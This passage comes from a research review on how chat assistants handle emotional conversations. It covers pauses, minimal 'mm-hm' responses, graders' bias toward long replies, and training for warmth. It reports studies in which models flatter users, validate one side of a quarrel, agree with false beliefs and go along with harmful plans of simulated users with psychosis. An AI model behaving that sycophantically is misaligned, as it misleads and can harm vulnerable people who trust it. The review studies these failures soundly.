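It is also unclear how many of the people in the live chats should have apologised. The Reddit community's verdict provided a rough standard for the imagined quarrels, but the real conflicts had none, and the researchers sought ambiguous ones. They also instructed the disapproving assistant to find fault with everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. For those people, being less willing to apologise may have been the better outcome.

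In a further analysis, the approving assistant's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may partly explain the assistant's effect. Cheng and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and the difference may simply result from instructing a model to defend someone. But if the difference did contribute to the effect, an assistant could do some good by asking what the sister might say about the quarrel, without declaring anyone wrong.

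The preference for approval may depend on tone. In the experiment with imagined quarrels, approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and the friendly style reduced this advantage by 0.63 points. If the first figure describes the machine-like style, which fits the reported averages, the advantage almost disappears when both replies are friendly. On the same reading, approval's advantage in people's willingness to return falls from 0.83 points to 0.26. Both estimates of the friendly style's effect are imprecise, and the one for willingness to return only just reached statistical significance. Still, they suggest that a friendly manner may restore much of the trust lost through disagreement, even though it didn't change people's judgement of the quarrel.

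Participants also had trouble telling approval from impartial advice. They described their assistant as "objective", "fair" or free from bias about equally often whichever version they had used. Someone who believes they have consulted a neutral party has little reason to discount what it told them, and may be worse off than if they had asked nobody.

### Pauses in a chat window

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, varied when an assistant replies. They first took 289 moments from ten YouTube counselling videos, each 20 to 60 minutes long, and sorted them into five kinds by how quickly the counsellor responded and what the response was for. One of the five kinds involves no pause.

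| Kind | When the counsellor used it | Length of pause | Share of the 289 moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective silence | The speaker wanted an experience or feeling acknowledged | 1–2 seconds | 21.5% |
| Facilitative silence | The speaker was vague, contradicted themselves or trailed off | 2–3 seconds | 31.5% |
| Empathic silence | The speaker was absorbed in an emotion or stuck in a harsh belief | 2–15 seconds | 16.0% |
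| Holding space | The speaker kept returning to something intensely painful | 3–16 seconds | 2.1% |
| Immediate response | The speaker asked for information or advice | None | 29.1% |

Most of these pauses are shorter than three seconds, the usual threshold for silence in therapy research, and the long pauses that clinicians write about are rare. The researchers selected the videos as examples of active listening. Some were simulated sessions, and several were by the same creator. The videos show how counsellors demonstrate good listening, which may differ from what helps a client.

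The researchers then built a chat program on GPT-4o that worked in four steps:

1. The model read the user's message and chose one of eight strategies, each belonging to one of the five kinds.
2. The strategy determined how long the program would wait. It also determined what sort of reply the model would write, such as an invitation to say more or a gentler way of seeing the problem.
3. During the wait, a status line told the user what was supposedly happening, for example "Assistant is reflecting quietly".
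4. The reply appeared gradually, with short breaks at commas and longer ones at ellipses.

Fifty people took part, 25 with the pausing program and 25 with one that replied as fast as GPT-4o allowed. Each person role-played someone with a career problem and someone with a relationship problem, for at least ten minutes each. With the career problem, users rated the pausing program's listening at 5.74 out of 7, against 5.05 for the fast program. Affective trust, the sense that the program cared about them, was also higher, at 5.45 against 4.73. With the relationship problem, neither difference was statistically significant. Users found the pausing program more human-like, smoother and more interactive with both problems, but they were no more confident in its competence with either.

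The result was stronger for careers, though one might expect pauses to matter most in talk about love. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people with a career problem wanted considered advice as well as comfort, and took the delay as a sign of thought. The program also chose its strategy less reliably in the relationship chats, where two researchers agreed with 81% of its choices, compared with 91% in the career chats. But the effect may be the same size for both problems, since with 25 people in each group it could easily reach significance for one and miss it for the other.

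The questionnaire results are also fragile because the researchers compared six ratings for each of two problems. After a strict correction for twelve tests, only the two differences in interactivity would remain significant. The interactivity rating came from a single question about whether the response pace felt interactive. Several questions about listening and trust also mentioned the pace, which may have drawn people's attention to it.

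People who used the pausing program exchanged more messages and used more emotional words and first-person pronouns. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper self-disclosure. But they counted total words, and people who send more messages will usually produce more words of every kind. Individual messages were about 20 words long, against 18 with the fast program, which was not a significant difference. The pausing program could also send a check-in after a minute without activity. If the fast program lacked this feature, the check-ins would have added to the difference in the number of messages.

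The main difficulty is that the two programs differed in more than timing. The pausing program had extra instructions to restate vague remarks, ask users to elaborate and start sentences for them to finish. These techniques encourage people to talk even when there is no delay. In its rarest mode, the program told users to take a deep breath. It also displayed a status line explaining each wait, while the fast program displayed only "Thinking..." and "Answering...". The experiment therefore tested the pauses, wording and labels together.

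Jiang and colleagues tried to rule out the wording of the replies as an explanation. They used a language model to score how similar the replies were in meaning, and found that replies from different groups were about as similar as replies within the pausing group (0.199 against 0.203 for the career problem). But replies from the same program scored only about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means identical, so the score probably reflects mostly what each reply was about, and may well miss whether a reply gives advice or asks the user to go on.

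The interviews show the effect of the pauses more clearly. One participant asked whether it was all right to check a partner's phone. The program took longer than usual to reply, then corrected them, and they found this more convincing than a fast answer would have been. A pause may therefore make disagreement easier to accept, because the assistant seems to have considered the question first. Other participants disliked waiting. One wondered whether the system was broken, another thought the status line was an excuse for slow loading, and a third forgot what they meant to say next.

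A pause also raises expectations of the reply. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which slower responses made people trust an algorithm more when its advice was accurate and less when it was poor. They warn that a long silence in a crisis could feel like abandonment, and that a generic reply afterward would make matters worse. All their participants came from East Asian cultural backgrounds, where silence can signal respect or careful thought, so people elsewhere may be less patient with pauses.

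### Silence in a room and delay on a screen

The experiments with human listeners give limited support for having a machine behave similarly. The German speakers who met a silent interviewer could see someone looking at them, which may be why they didn't mind the silence. A chat user sees only a screen and can't tell a deliberate pause from a slow server unless a label explains it, and the label then contributes to any effect the pause has.

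A therapist's silence also lets the client go on talking, whereas a user of the program that Jiang and colleagues built has already sent a message and knows an answer is coming. Some participants used the time, and one liked being able to type while the reply was still appearing. But most of the pauses delayed an answer, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether people would think further if an assistant waited for them to continue.

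None of these experiments separates the effect of a machine's silence from the effect of its wording. Researchers could do this by giving everyone the same replies and status line and varying only the delay. They could then keep the delay fixed and vary the status line, so that some users read "reflecting" and others read "loading". Adding a neutral assistant to Cheng and colleagues' design would test the effect of withheld approval, provided all three assistants replied at the same speed and in the same tone.

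Such tests would also need to last longer. All the experiments described here measured people's reactions during or right after a single session. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they should apologise, but didn't find out whether anyone did. A user who has cut off a sister might resent a noncommittal reply at first and be glad of it a month later, or might take the question to a more agreeable assistant the same night.

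## Whether models hold back when the moment calls for it

The pausing program that Jiang and colleagues built followed their instructions about when to hold back, but an ordinary chat assistant has to work out from the conversation that someone wants to keep talking. Qi tested whether models can do this, starting with the kind of conversation that developers use to train them.

### The missing "mm-hm"

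Qi compared seven collections of counselling dialogues. Human counsellors took part in three of them, and language models wrote the other four. To find minimal responses, a program first selected counsellor turns of at most ten English words, or 15 Chinese or Japanese characters, and discarded questions, suggestions, greetings and thanks. GPT-5.4-mini then classified each remaining turn, in context, as a backchannel ("I see"), a brief empathic remark ("That sounds really hard") or something else. Qi checked samples from the human collections by hand and agreed with the model's labels more than 94% of the time in every category.

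| Collection | Language | Origin | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI | English | Transcripts of public counselling videos | 4,859 | 1,005 (20.7%) |
| KokoroChat | Japanese | Text role play by trained counsellors | 237,735 | 11,302 (4.8%) |
| PsyDial-D4 | Chinese | Online text counselling, with clients' messages reworded for privacy | 90,031 | 3,639 (4.0%) |
| SmileChat | Chinese | Written by a model | 309,698 | 69 |
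| CACTUS | English | Written by a model | 491,304 | 3 |
| PsyDTCorpus | Chinese | Written by a model | 86,054 | 1 |
| CPsyCounD | Chinese | Written by a model | 24,220 | 1 |

The model-written collections contain 74 minimal responses in about 911,000 turns. Their counsellors ask questions instead, ending 67% of their turns with a question mark in PsyDTCorpus and 44% in CPsyCounD.

The English figure comes from videos of spoken counselling. In one, the counsellor says "Mm-hmm" while a client is partway through saying they have smoked for 40 years, since they were 14. The 4 to 5% from text counselling is a fairer standard for a chat assistant.

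Qi counted a short turn only if the client's next message reached a minimum length. This rule excludes minimal responses that got little reply, like the ones Fenner found in Heidelberg, so the counts understate how often counsellors try them.

### Brief when told to be

Qi then took about 300 moments in each language when a human counsellor had given a minimal response, and asked models to write the next counsellor turn. One prompt only told the model to act as a professional counsellor. The other told it to prefer a short response such as "I see" while the client was expressing emotions or describing experiences, and to say more only when truly necessary.

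| Language | Who replied | Minimal responses | Quality score (highest possible 2.25) | Risk of interrupting (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0% | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| Chinese | GPT-5.4, told to be brief | 97.2% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | Model retrained on PsyDial-D4 | 12.7% | 1.22 | 1.85 |
| Chinese | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0% | 2.12 | 2.81 |
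| Japanese | GPT-5.4, told to be brief | 82.0% | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Japanese | Model retrained on KokoroChat | 82.7% | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| English | Llama 3, ordinary prompt | 0% | 1.98 | 3.94 |
| English | Llama 3, told to be brief | 95.0% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| English | Human counsellors | 100% | 0.68 | 0.02 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 gave no minimal responses at any of the 584 moments. Its Chinese replies averaged 132 characters, while the human counsellors used about five. With the instruction, it was brief nearly every time in Chinese and about four times in five in Japanese. Smaller models followed the instruction less reliably. Qwen3-8B was brief 24% of the time in Chinese, and a Japanese version of Llama 3.1 was brief 35% of the time.

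Qi didn't test GPT-5.4 in English. The small Llama 3 model did well on the English transcripts once it had the instruction, but those transcripts may have made the task easier, because a hyphen often marks where a client hasn't finished speaking.

Qi also retrained two models on the human collections, after removing every conversation that supplied a test moment. The Japanese model gave a minimal response 82.7% of the time and the Chinese one 12.7%. The two had different base models and different kinds of training, so it's hard to know what caused the gap. Both gave minimal responses far more often than two Chinese counselling models trained on model-written dialogues, which scored 0% and 0.35%.

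Every moment in this test called for a minimal response, so a program that answered "mm-hm" to everything would have scored 100%. GPT-5.4's score of 97% therefore shows that the model can follow an instruction to be brief, but not that it can tell when to be. The same instruction might have led it to say "I see" to someone who needed an answer urgently, but Qi didn't measure that kind of mistake. Qi does warn that a counsellor who keeps saying "Hmm" may come across as mechanical or irritating.

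The retrained Japanese model is slightly more encouraging. Qi counted minimal responses in fewer than 5% of the counsellor turns in its source collection. If the model had copied that rate regardless of context, it would have scored about 5% on the test moments. It has probably learned something about timing, but only a test that included ordinary moments could confirm this.

### Graders that like a full answer

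Developers often have one language model grade another's replies, and these grades can affect both training and published rankings. Qi used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as graders, with a scoring prompt from earlier research. The prompt allows up to two points for comprehensiveness, three each for professionalism and authenticity, and one for safety. The quality score is the average of the four, so it can't exceed 2.25.

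GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies scored within 0.02 of that maximum. When GPT-5.4 held back, its score fell to 0.41, close to the human counsellors' 0.46. A developer who chose between the two versions by this score would pick the one that interrupts the client. Across all the languages and models, quality scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the risk of interrupting.

That correlation is partly a product of the method, because both scores depend heavily on length. When the graders judged interruption, they could see that the client had kept talking after the counsellor's murmur, so almost any long reply would have looked like an intrusion. When they judged quality, they saw all the replies to a moment side by side, so a one-word reply could hardly seem comprehensive beside a full paragraph. The fault probably lies more in the scoring prompt than in the graders, since Qi had already used the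 same two models to check that the moments suited the test. But no clinician or client rated the replies, so nobody knows whether the human counsellors deserved higher scores.

Other scoring schemes have a similar preference built in. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, rates emotional validation on a ten-point scale that draws on Linehan's levels of validation. Mere presence scores about 2, accurately reflecting the emotion about 4, and connecting it with the user's situation about 7. For the user with the sister, "Mm-hm" would score about 2 and "You've cut her off, and you're still asking yourself whether that was right" about 4, however well either suited the moment. The scale does penalise generic warmth and silver linings offered too early.

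In *CARE-MH* (2026), which brings several mental-health tests under one procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored human answers 3.59 on average on one test and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers 4.76. This is weaker evidence of a bias against holding back, because the test uses single written questions, for which a full answer is often appropriate, and Gemini's answers may have been better.

### Asking instead of listening

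A model can withhold its opinion and still leave the client little room. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts what therapists do into ten moves. Inquiry covers questions, and shared understanding covers reflecting, paraphrasing and validating. The other eight are interpreting, challenging, setting goals, planning actions, teaching a skill, explaining how a problem works, strengthening the motivation to change, and checking how the therapy itself is going.

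Five licensed psychologists who had not designed the scheme labelled 2,620 therapist turns from human and simulated sessions. Their agreement averaged 0.63 on the human transcripts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A language model then labelled the remaining turns and agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another.

Baldo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra real transcripts of cognitive behavioural and related therapies, cut off at successive points, and had them write the therapist's next turn. The models asked questions in 64% of turns and showed shared understanding in 18%, compared with 27% and 57% for the human therapists. In one session, a client said that their marriage had ended and that they felt very low and anxious. The therapist suggested starting with the depression. Fourteen of the 16 model replies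 at that point only asked a question, such as how long ago the divorce had happened.

Part of this excess of questions may come from the instructions. Baldo and colleagues told the models to write at most two sentences, do one thing per turn and dig into specifics, and said that a single question was enough. A model that must choose between reflecting and asking, and is told to dig, will tend to ask. But when the models ran entire sessions with a simulated client under the same rules, questions fell to 46% of turns and shared understanding rose to 45%. The human transcripts may therefore have affected the models in a way that has little to do with how they behave in an ordinary chat.

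The category of shared understanding is a bigger problem for studying restraint, because the labelling rules group "mm-hm" and "I see" with reassurance and praise for a client's idea. The human therapists' 57% could be mostly murmurs, careful reflections or approval. The scheme also has no category for silence. If a therapist waits twelve seconds and the client goes on, as happened in the Belgian sessions, there is no therapist turn to label.

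The most useful result concerns changing a model's choices without retraining it. Baldo and colleagues turned the moves into tools, functions a model can call while it works. The model had to call at least one move before each reply, then write a reply that carried it out. For comparison, they put the same descriptions of the moves in the prompt and let the model write as usual.

Without help, the models' percentages differed from the therapists' by an average of 7.8 percentage points across the moves. The descriptions in the prompt reduced the difference only to 7.3 points, while the tools reduced it to 4.2. The difference fell most for GPT-5.6 Terra, from 9.3 points to 2.2, and least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 9.5 to 7.5.

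A model could match the therapists' overall mix of moves and still make every move at the wrong time. Baldo and colleagues therefore checked whether at least one of four attempts matched the move that most of the psychologists had seen in the therapist's actual turn. The tools raised the match rate from 55% to 63%. This modest gain suggests that a model does better when it has to decide what kind of reply to give before it starts writing. A tool for saying almost nothing would be an obvious addition, because without one the model has to make a move every turn.

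All the researchers work for Sword Health, a health company that may have a commercial interest in showing that such systems can be steered. They don't present the human mix as a standard of good therapy, and they warn that matching it isn't evidence of clinical competence.

### Comfort when someone wants comfort

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on "advice restraint", which means listening to someone who wants to be heard instead of trying to solve the problem. Each model had three-turn conversations with simulated users, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them from 1 to 10.

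The leading models averaged 8.28 on advice restraint, their lowest result on any of nine scales. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower on restraint than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, but only 0.32 points lower on average across all nine scales, so an overall ranking would have hidden the drop. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give advice only if asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32. Its scores from two graders from other companies also rose, but by less than half as much.

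This resembles what Qi found with GPT-5.4, which could also hold back when told to. Without special instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 8.47 for advice restraint, though it never produced a minimal response in Qi's test. These results don't conflict, because three warm paragraphs without a suggestion can score well for advice restraint and still leave the client no room to continue.

A good score also doesn't mean that a model withholds approval. Huang and colleagues checked their scale by instructing one model to play several extreme characters. A character that refused every request and recited a helpline scored 2.0, so a cold refusal doesn't count as restraint. But a sycophantic character scored 7.0. Approval can come without advice, as when a model tells the user with the sister, "You were so right, and you're so strong."

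The scale is also only weakly linked to people's experience. Huang and colleagues applied eight of their scales to 65 real support conversations whose participants had filled in ratings. The average score correlated at only 0.17 with how empathic the person seeking help found the supporter, and at 0.06 with how much that person's distress eased.

Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether models give unwanted advice or offer comfort in place of an answer. They wrote 230 messages and scored the replies of 18 models by hand. In 35 of the messages, a distressed user wants only emotional support, so a reply fails if it turns to problem-solving. In another 130, the user has a practical goal and a real obstacle, and is sometimes distressed as well. To score these, raters imagine deleting every purely supportive sentence and ask whether an adequate answer remains.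 In one example, a frightened user has lost their job, has two months of savings and wants to know what to do first. The reply "Take time to process this. You're not alone" fails because nothing remains after the deletion.

Seven leading models offered unwanted solutions in 8.2% of requests for support and gave comfort instead of help in 2.6% of requests for help. GPT-5.4 offered unwanted solutions in two of the 35 requests for support, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three, and Mistral 7B, a small model, in 42%. A model that avoids one mistake may still make the other. DeepSeek-V3 never replaced help with comfort but offered unwanted solutions in 23% of requests for support, so making it less warm wouldn't have helped.

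These rates look far better than Qi's, probably because the test is easier. A user who says they just need to vent has told the model what to do, whereas Qi's clients had only begun a story. In both studies, as in the one by Huang and colleagues, models were much better at holding back when someone had asked them to.

Ariel and Laban judge every reply by the user's stated goal, so their test is unsuitable for some forms of restraint. The user with the sister wants a verdict, so a reply that only reflected the question back would probably fail, although a client-centred therapist might consider it the right one. The test also allows flattery if the reply helps as well. In a separate set of 80 replies, the human raters found 28 that were sycophantic and six that replaced help with comfort, but only three that did both.

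### When comfort is the problem

These scores conflict with clinical theory in one of Huang and colleagues' cases, where a user with health anxiety asks for reassurance. GPT-4.1 scored 9.0 for advice restraint and GPT-5 scored 4.5, so GPT-4.1 appears to have handled the user much better. An exposure therapist's judgment would depend on how each model comforted the user. "You're fine, this is nothing serious" offers no advice and might score well, but it could also complete the ritual that keeps the anxiety going. Suggesting a way to put off the next symptom search could help the user more but lose points because it is advice.

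Researchers don't agree on how to score reassurance, so the same soothing sentence could count against a model in one study and raise its score in another. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025), a position paper on over-cautious health answers, labels direct reassurance as something that may hinder long-term recovery from anxiety. It has separate labels for advice to monitor unlikely symptoms, which can feed compulsive checking, and for practical help with the anxiety itself. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) instead scores how well a reply calms the user, and a reply can earn the highest mark by combining reassurance with a slower pace and a grounding exercise. It does separate validating a feeling from deciding who was right, so it wouldn't necessarily reward taking the user's side in a dispute.

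Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader audit that included users who seek reassurance, reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities, such as OCD, psychosis or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or quick relief from doubt. A model played each user and tried to draw nine chatbots into a harmful reply over up to ten turns. Another model graded the 810 conversations for concerning behaviour.

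Reassurance-seeking produced less concerning behaviour than any other aim, and OCD less than any other vulnerability. Exposure therapists worry about reassurance in this situation, and a low overall score doesn't mean that the chatbots withheld it. A grader looking for harm may see little in a kind and probably true answer, and the damage that therapists describe comes from repeating it over weeks. In the researchers' analysis, most of the variation in risk scores followed a general scale from good care to plainly concerning replies. Reassurance, avoidance and dependence on the chatbot formed part of a second, much smaller pattern, and the OCD conversations tended towards that side of it.

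The audit gives better evidence on agreement with harmful beliefs and plans. Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. The chatbots differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concern, even though the simulated users were pushing it to behave badly. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. All nine models are older, and newer versions had generally done better than the ones they replaced, so current models may score lower.

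Twenty-seven clinicians rated samples of the conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the grader's and 0.41 with one another's, so even clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning. Microsoft AI, which employs one of the lead researchers, paid for this part of the work, though none of the nine chatbots was Microsoft's.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether one better reply could change the rest of a conversation. They replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more for concern with a calmer one, then let the chatbot and the simulated user continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the benefit showed no clear sign of fading. That is a small improvement on a ten-point scale, and a chatbot would probably have to hold back more than once if the user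 kept pressing.

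## Training models to agree less without turning cold

Developers can't correct a chatbot's replies one at a time, so they would have to train it to hold back agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that people respond separately to a reply's verdict and its tone, but a model may learn the two together. In much of the human writing that models learn from, people who want to seem kind soften the truth or avoid contradicting anyone. Training on kind replies could therefore teach a model to agree, and training it to agree less could make it colder.

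### Warmer models made more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer. The models ranged from a Llama model with eight billion parameters to GPT-4o. The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving the meaning and the facts, then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies.

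The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The averages for the four tests ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 points, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the same title, most models answer that the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack is a hoax, while a warm one may answer that coughing is "an interesting response".

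The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote.

| The user's message contained | Additional wrong answers from warm models |
|---|---|
| A question with deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| A question alone | 7.4 points |
| A question with a false belief | 11.0 points |
| A question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

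These figures come from several statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. Most of the gap appeared even when the user expressed no belief, so agreement explains only part of it. But the warm models did worst with users who were sad or mistaken, and the user with the sister may be both. The main tests only used questions with known answers, unlike that user's question. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models also approve of users too readily when giving personal advice.

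The researchers checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Telling three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently.

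In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', so retraining on these conversations didn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

### How much of the damage comes from warmth

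In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the damage comes from the change of training data. A finished model that trains on thousands of unrelated chats may lose some of its abilities, whatever the tone of the chats. To test this, they rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of about eight billion parameters on three versions of it.

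The first version kept ChatGPT's original replies. The second made every reply warm, using the earlier study's instructions. The third adapted the tone to the subject. Its replies were direct about facts and code, firm about mistaken claims, professional about medicine and safety, and warm about personal troubles.

| Test | Model | Before | Original replies | All warm | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
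| Rejecting common falsehoods | Llama 3.1 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| | Qwen3 | 82% | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| Honesty under pressure | Llama 3.1 | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% |
| | Qwen3 | 31% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 42% | 57% | 72% |
| Empathy in counselling (1 to 5) | Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 | 3.36 |
| | Qwen3 | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 | 3.16 |
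| | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 | 3.32 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance on common falsehoods at least as much as training on the warm ones. The adapted tone gave the best honesty score in all three models. The honesty test includes requests for disinformation, such as a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the model's response contradicts what it says elsewhere. Declining to write such an article is quite different from telling an upset person that they may have been cruel.

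The method that did most for honesty didn't preserve warmth. The adapted models' empathy scores fell below the starting point in all three cases, even though the dataset prescribed warm replies to people with personal troubles. Shi and colleagues warn against reading much into these scores, because the test uses only 100 distinct counselling questions and GPT-4o does the scoring.

If the change of data were the whole cause, the cold models in the first study should also have become less accurate, and mostly they didn't. However, cold rewriting may make answers more direct and so more accurate, which could hide some damage from the data. The control used by Shi and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it kept ChatGPT's old replies unchanged, while rewriting may have improved the others. The two teams also tested models of different sizes, and small models may be easier to damage. The cold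 models had at least 32 billion parameters, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original claim. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples from sources that resembled the tests, which largely prevented the general loss of ability. Making every reply warm still lowered honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Adapting the tone did better in each model, although two remained less honest than before training. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't isolate the effect of warmth, but it does suggest that answering everything warmly is a poor policy even when the training data suit the task.

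The first study's result on false beliefs also stands for now, because Shi and colleagues measured agreement with opinions. They described a user's views to the model, then had it choose an answer to a philosophical, political or research question. On this test, even their best retrained model departed from the user's view only 9.6% of the time. It remains unclear how much warmth itself reduces accuracy, but changing the tone clearly wasn't enough to stop models agreeing.

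### Where the validation comes from

Developers also need to know which stage of training to change. Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy was in place before preference training. They scored several habits separately on requests for personal advice. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, validated the user in 19% of replies after mid-training, an extra stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that here used worked reasoning. The rate was 81% after supervised fine-tuning and 74% at the end of training. People answering the same requests validated the user 19% of the time.

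The jump from 19 to 81% probably overstates the increase. At the earlier checkpoint, the model wrote out its reasoning instead of a reply, and Yang and colleagues caution against comparing that checkpoint directly with the others. After pre-training, validation appeared in 37% of SmolLM3's coherent replies, so the rise from 37 to 81% is a safer comparison. In the two other models, validation rose from 47 to 84% and from 44 to 65% between the end of pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

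The models began accepting the user's premise even earlier. After pre-training, all three did so in more than 90% of their coherent replies, compared with 63% for people. A developer who removed comforting phrases from the fine-tuning examples might therefore get a model that sounds cooler but still assumes the sister was at fault.

A high validation score isn't necessarily a fault, because the test counts emotional support that a person may well need. A harsher test used 1,591 quarrels, each told once by the original poster and once from the other party's side. The finished Tülu 3 model cleared both parties in 99.7% of the quarrels, OLMo 3 in 87.5% and SmolLM3 in 60.5%. But the test allowed only two verdicts, so a model that nearly always chooses the same one may be biased toward that verdict more than toward whoever is asking.

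To see which training data encouraged agreement, Yang and colleagues compared each model's internal activity when it chose an answer that matched a user's opinion with its activity when it chose one that didn't. They used the average difference as a pattern associated with agreeing, then measured how strongly samples of the training data produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples did so to a broadly similar degree, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In every model, the four datasets with the strongest pattern all came from fine-tuning. The examples that produced the pattern most strongly often involved personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased".

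This is only suggestive, because a dataset can produce the pattern without causing the habit. Models that had already gone through preference training also wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human graders' preferences could have entered through those examples.

The findings give developers good reason to start with the example replies, which they choose. They could remove endorsement that the facts don't support and keep acknowledgement of feelings. Preference training is still worth changing. During that stage, OLMo 3's rate of validating posters whom the Reddit community had blamed rose from 74% to 88%, while SmolLM3's fell from 62% to 52%. Developers can also retrain a model on one kind of conversation, as Anthropic has done with relationship advice and Qi did with human counselling.

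Researchers can also suppress the pattern while the model is running. Yang and colleagues tried this on 20 prompts from people seeking agreement or praise, and sycophancy scores fell by 5 to 11 points out of 100. Only the largest drop, in OLMo 3, was clearly more than noise. Strengthening the pattern raised SmolLM3's score by 26.5 points, so sycophancy was much easier to add than to remove in that model.

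### Rewarding a therapist's skills

Developers can also reward a model for doing what a good therapist would do instead of approving. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to judge sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The scale covers 11 skills, each scored from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The researchers dropped two skills because clinicians' ratings of them agreed poorly, leaving nine that include understanding, collaboration, asking for feedback and focusing on the client's key thoughts.

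Training repeated four steps:

1. One model played a patient, using a profile of beliefs and habits, and the model in training played the therapist.
2. The pair held four separate conversations of up to ten turns.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored each whole conversation.
4. The training method compared the four scores and made the therapist's replies in the better conversations more likely.

The reward for a conversation was:

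R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉)/6 − 0.1 × v

Here s₁ to s₉ are the scores for the nine skills, and v is the number of safety failures. The four possible failures are giving medical advice and neglecting a crisis, abuse or a patient's inability to function. One more point on a single skill adds about 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for one safety failure. Still, when the researchers removed the penalty, the rate of safety failures rose from 0.13 to 0.43, perhaps because the penalty could decide between conversations with similar skill scores.

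Two clinicians then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score of a four-billion-parameter model rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, which is slightly better than satisfactory. Scores for understanding rose from 0.26 to 0.67, and scores for interpersonal effectiveness, which includes warmth, rose from 0.38 to 0.67. This is the best sign among these studies that a model can rely less on validation without becoming cold.

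Before training, the model often offered general validation. Afterwards, it more often identified a patient's automatic thoughts, reflected the beliefs underneath and worked out a next step with the patient. In an invented example based on the sister message, the model might reply before training, "Your feelings are completely valid, and you deserve peace." After training, it might reply, "That sounds like a painful moment. What went through your mind just before you said it?" The second reply still acknowledges the pain, but asks about a specific thought instead of offering general comfort.

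The reward doesn't include approval, however, so any reduction in unwarranted agreement is a side effect. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained model would tell a patient they were wrong. The patients were also simulated, so they didn't get tired of structured questions.

A high score also partly reflects the style of therapy. When the researchers applied the same automatic scoring to 133 recorded sessions by human counsellors, the good sessions averaged 0.41 and the poor ones 0.13, compared with 0.59 for the trained model. These scores don't establish that a small model is a better therapist than a good counsellor, because the counsellors were using motivational interviewing and had no reason to follow the CBT scale closely. The scale rewards agendas and homework but gives little credit for listening quietly.

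### One pair of replies, six graders

Suppose a developer wants to use the sister message, with its closing "I was right, wasn't I?", in preference training. A useful pair would keep the warmth constant and change only the verdict:

- **Reply A:** "That must have been painful to say. Yes, you were right. You don't owe her anything."
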